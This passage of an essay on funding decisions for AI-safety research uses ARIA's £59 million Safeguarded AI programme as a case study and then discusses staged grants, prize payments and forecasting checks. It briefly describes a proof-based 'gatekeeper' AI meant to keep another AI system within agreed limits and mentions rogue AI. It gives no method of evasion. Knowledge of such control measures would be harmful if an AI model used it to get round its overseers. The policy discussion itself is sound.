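Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to revise estimates like these during a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proofs to keep another AI system within agreed limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made the hoped-for benefit conditional on the programme creating a worldwide scientific consensus that the method was feasible, could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, and would be profitable enough along the way. Rival developers of advanced AI would then have reason to agree to use it.

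ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning part of the work if it received a credible proposal. It cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said a dedicated team had become much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He also thought ARIA would probably not have found a team worth selecting.

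In the formula, this change raises the execution probability without the grant. Suppose an £18 million grant would give a 60% chance of developing some capability. If the chance without the grant is 10%, the grant adds 50 percentage points. If AI companies are likely to develop it anyway, so that the chance without the grant is 55%, the grant adds only 5 points.

ARIA also became less hopeful about adoption. Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, judged in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. By then ARIA had moved the £18 million into tools that let AI systems produce software and models with proofs of correctness. The programme had also assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. The programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, calls that hypothesis false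 and gives this as a reason for shifting the planned applications from systems such as power grids towards cybersecurity.

ARIA made these changes because its view had changed of what others would build, what governments would agree to and what the world would look like by the time the work was done, not because the mathematics had failed. The new programme may well be worth the money, but the case for it is that it would make society more resilient, so any estimate of risk reduction that relied on an international consensus no longer applies. The programme also depends on uncertain assumptions, including that AI systems will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

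### Four tools for funders

The simplest step is for a funder to use its application form to ask for the risk with and without the plan, the chance of success with and without the grant, and other possible sources of funding. *Predicting Progress* (Wu 2024) describes a pilot by the Federation of American Scientists that did part of this. Twenty experts each reviewed one of five life science proposals. For each of two milestones, they estimated the probability of success, then the scientific and social impact if the team succeeded. Many liked estimating these separately. One said that reviewers who doubt a project will work tend to mark down its impact too.

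The pilot had no control group, so it can't show that the method leads to better choices. Some reviewers felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals gave few details of the research methods. The three questions also left out how likely each milestone was without the grant, and a funder needs that estimate for the worked case.

Outside forecasters can check the applicant's answers. The forecasting site Metaculus invited amateur and professional forecasters to assess the same five proposals in a public tournament, *FRO Casting*. GiveWell has posted questions about its own grants there and judged the comments for prizes funded by Metaculus and other donors. According to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*, the most useful comments added evidence or criticised particular assumptions. One commenter took the outside view, which project teams tend to neglect, by comparing a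 water programme's targets with the record of other infrastructure projects in India.

AI may make such checks much cheaper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that language models would match the best human forecasters around late 2026, but it leaves open whether they would do as well on vague, long-range questions. Language models could probably help with "Will a company adopt this test by 2028?" sooner than with "How much would the test lower the risk of catastrophe?"

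A funder can spend less on grants that fail by paying in stages. Suppose the team can test its method for $600,000, with a 30% chance of a promising result. If the result is promising, the team needs the other $2.4 million and has a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 15%, but the funder pays the $2.4 million only 30% of the time. The average cost falls from $3 million to $1.32 million, and the cost per point of risk removed falls from $4 million to about $1.8 million. This assumes that a method that would have worked always passes the test.

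A later stage can also depend on other people's cooperation. GiveWell will release $54 million of its grant for extra net campaigns only if the national malaria programme and other partners agree. An AI safety funder could hold back the money for rolling out a test until a company agrees to run it. ARIA had not yet awarded its £18 million when its expectations changed, so it could easily put the money elsewhere, though teams preparing bids presumably lost some work.

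A funder can also pay only for results. A promise of $20 million if companies adopt the test costs $3 million on average at a 15% chance of success. This protects the funder if the team fails, but the team has to find money for the work in the meantime, which favours rich applicants. The promise can also reward people for things that would have happened anyway. In the worked case, the chance of adoption without this funder is 10%, so two-thirds of the payments would go to successes that didn't need the promise.

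Results need independent checking too. The charity's own monitoring of the chlorine dispensers showed far higher use than a separate study did, even though nobody was paying the charity per user. The effect of a safety test would be even harder to check, since a company could officially adopt the test and ignore its warnings, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that the test prevented.

### The case against heavy discounting

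A funder can easily apply the same discount twice. If its staff already allowed for other funders when they put the probability that the plan would be carried out without the grant at 5%, halving the grant's value to account for those funders would count them twice. The grant would be worth 1.5 points without that halving.

The forecasting records also give some reason not to lower small probabilities further, since unlikely events happened more often than staff expected at both Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. If the 15% in the worked case should be 22%, the grant removes about 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.75. But the 5% may be too low for the same reason, which would make the increase smaller.

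Heavy discounting could leave ambitious work underfunded. The formula doesn't favour safe projects, since a 5-point rise in the chance of removing 15 points of risk is worth as much as removing 0.75 points for certain. But reviewers may find the certain benefit easier to defend. Wu reports that American science agencies' grant reviews are biased against risky proposals, and the pilot scored impact on an exponential scale partly to counter that bias.

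Staged payments can add to the problem if teams choose work that will give them something to show at the first review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* points to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which takes the opposite approach and gives exceptional scientists stable funding so that they depend less on individual grants. That approach suits a funder who trusts the researcher's judgement more than any forecast about the project.

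If a funder cuts every claim by the same fraction, applicants will learn to inflate their claims. Suppose two tests would each lower the risk by 15 points, but one team claims 15 and the other claims 30. Halving the claims gives 7.5 and 15, so the funder still favors the team that exaggerated. The funder can reduce the temptation to exaggerate by using its own default-world estimate for every applicant and by applying smaller discounts to teams whose earlier forecasts came true. It also has to be willing to fund people who admit that they will probably fail, because otherwise applicants with a 15% chance of success will claim 80%.

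The same goes for the funder's own staff. If a funder makes 20 independent grants, each with a 15% chance of success, about 17 will fail, though there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. If grantmakers lose standing with every failure, they will stop recommending such grants or start overstating the odds.
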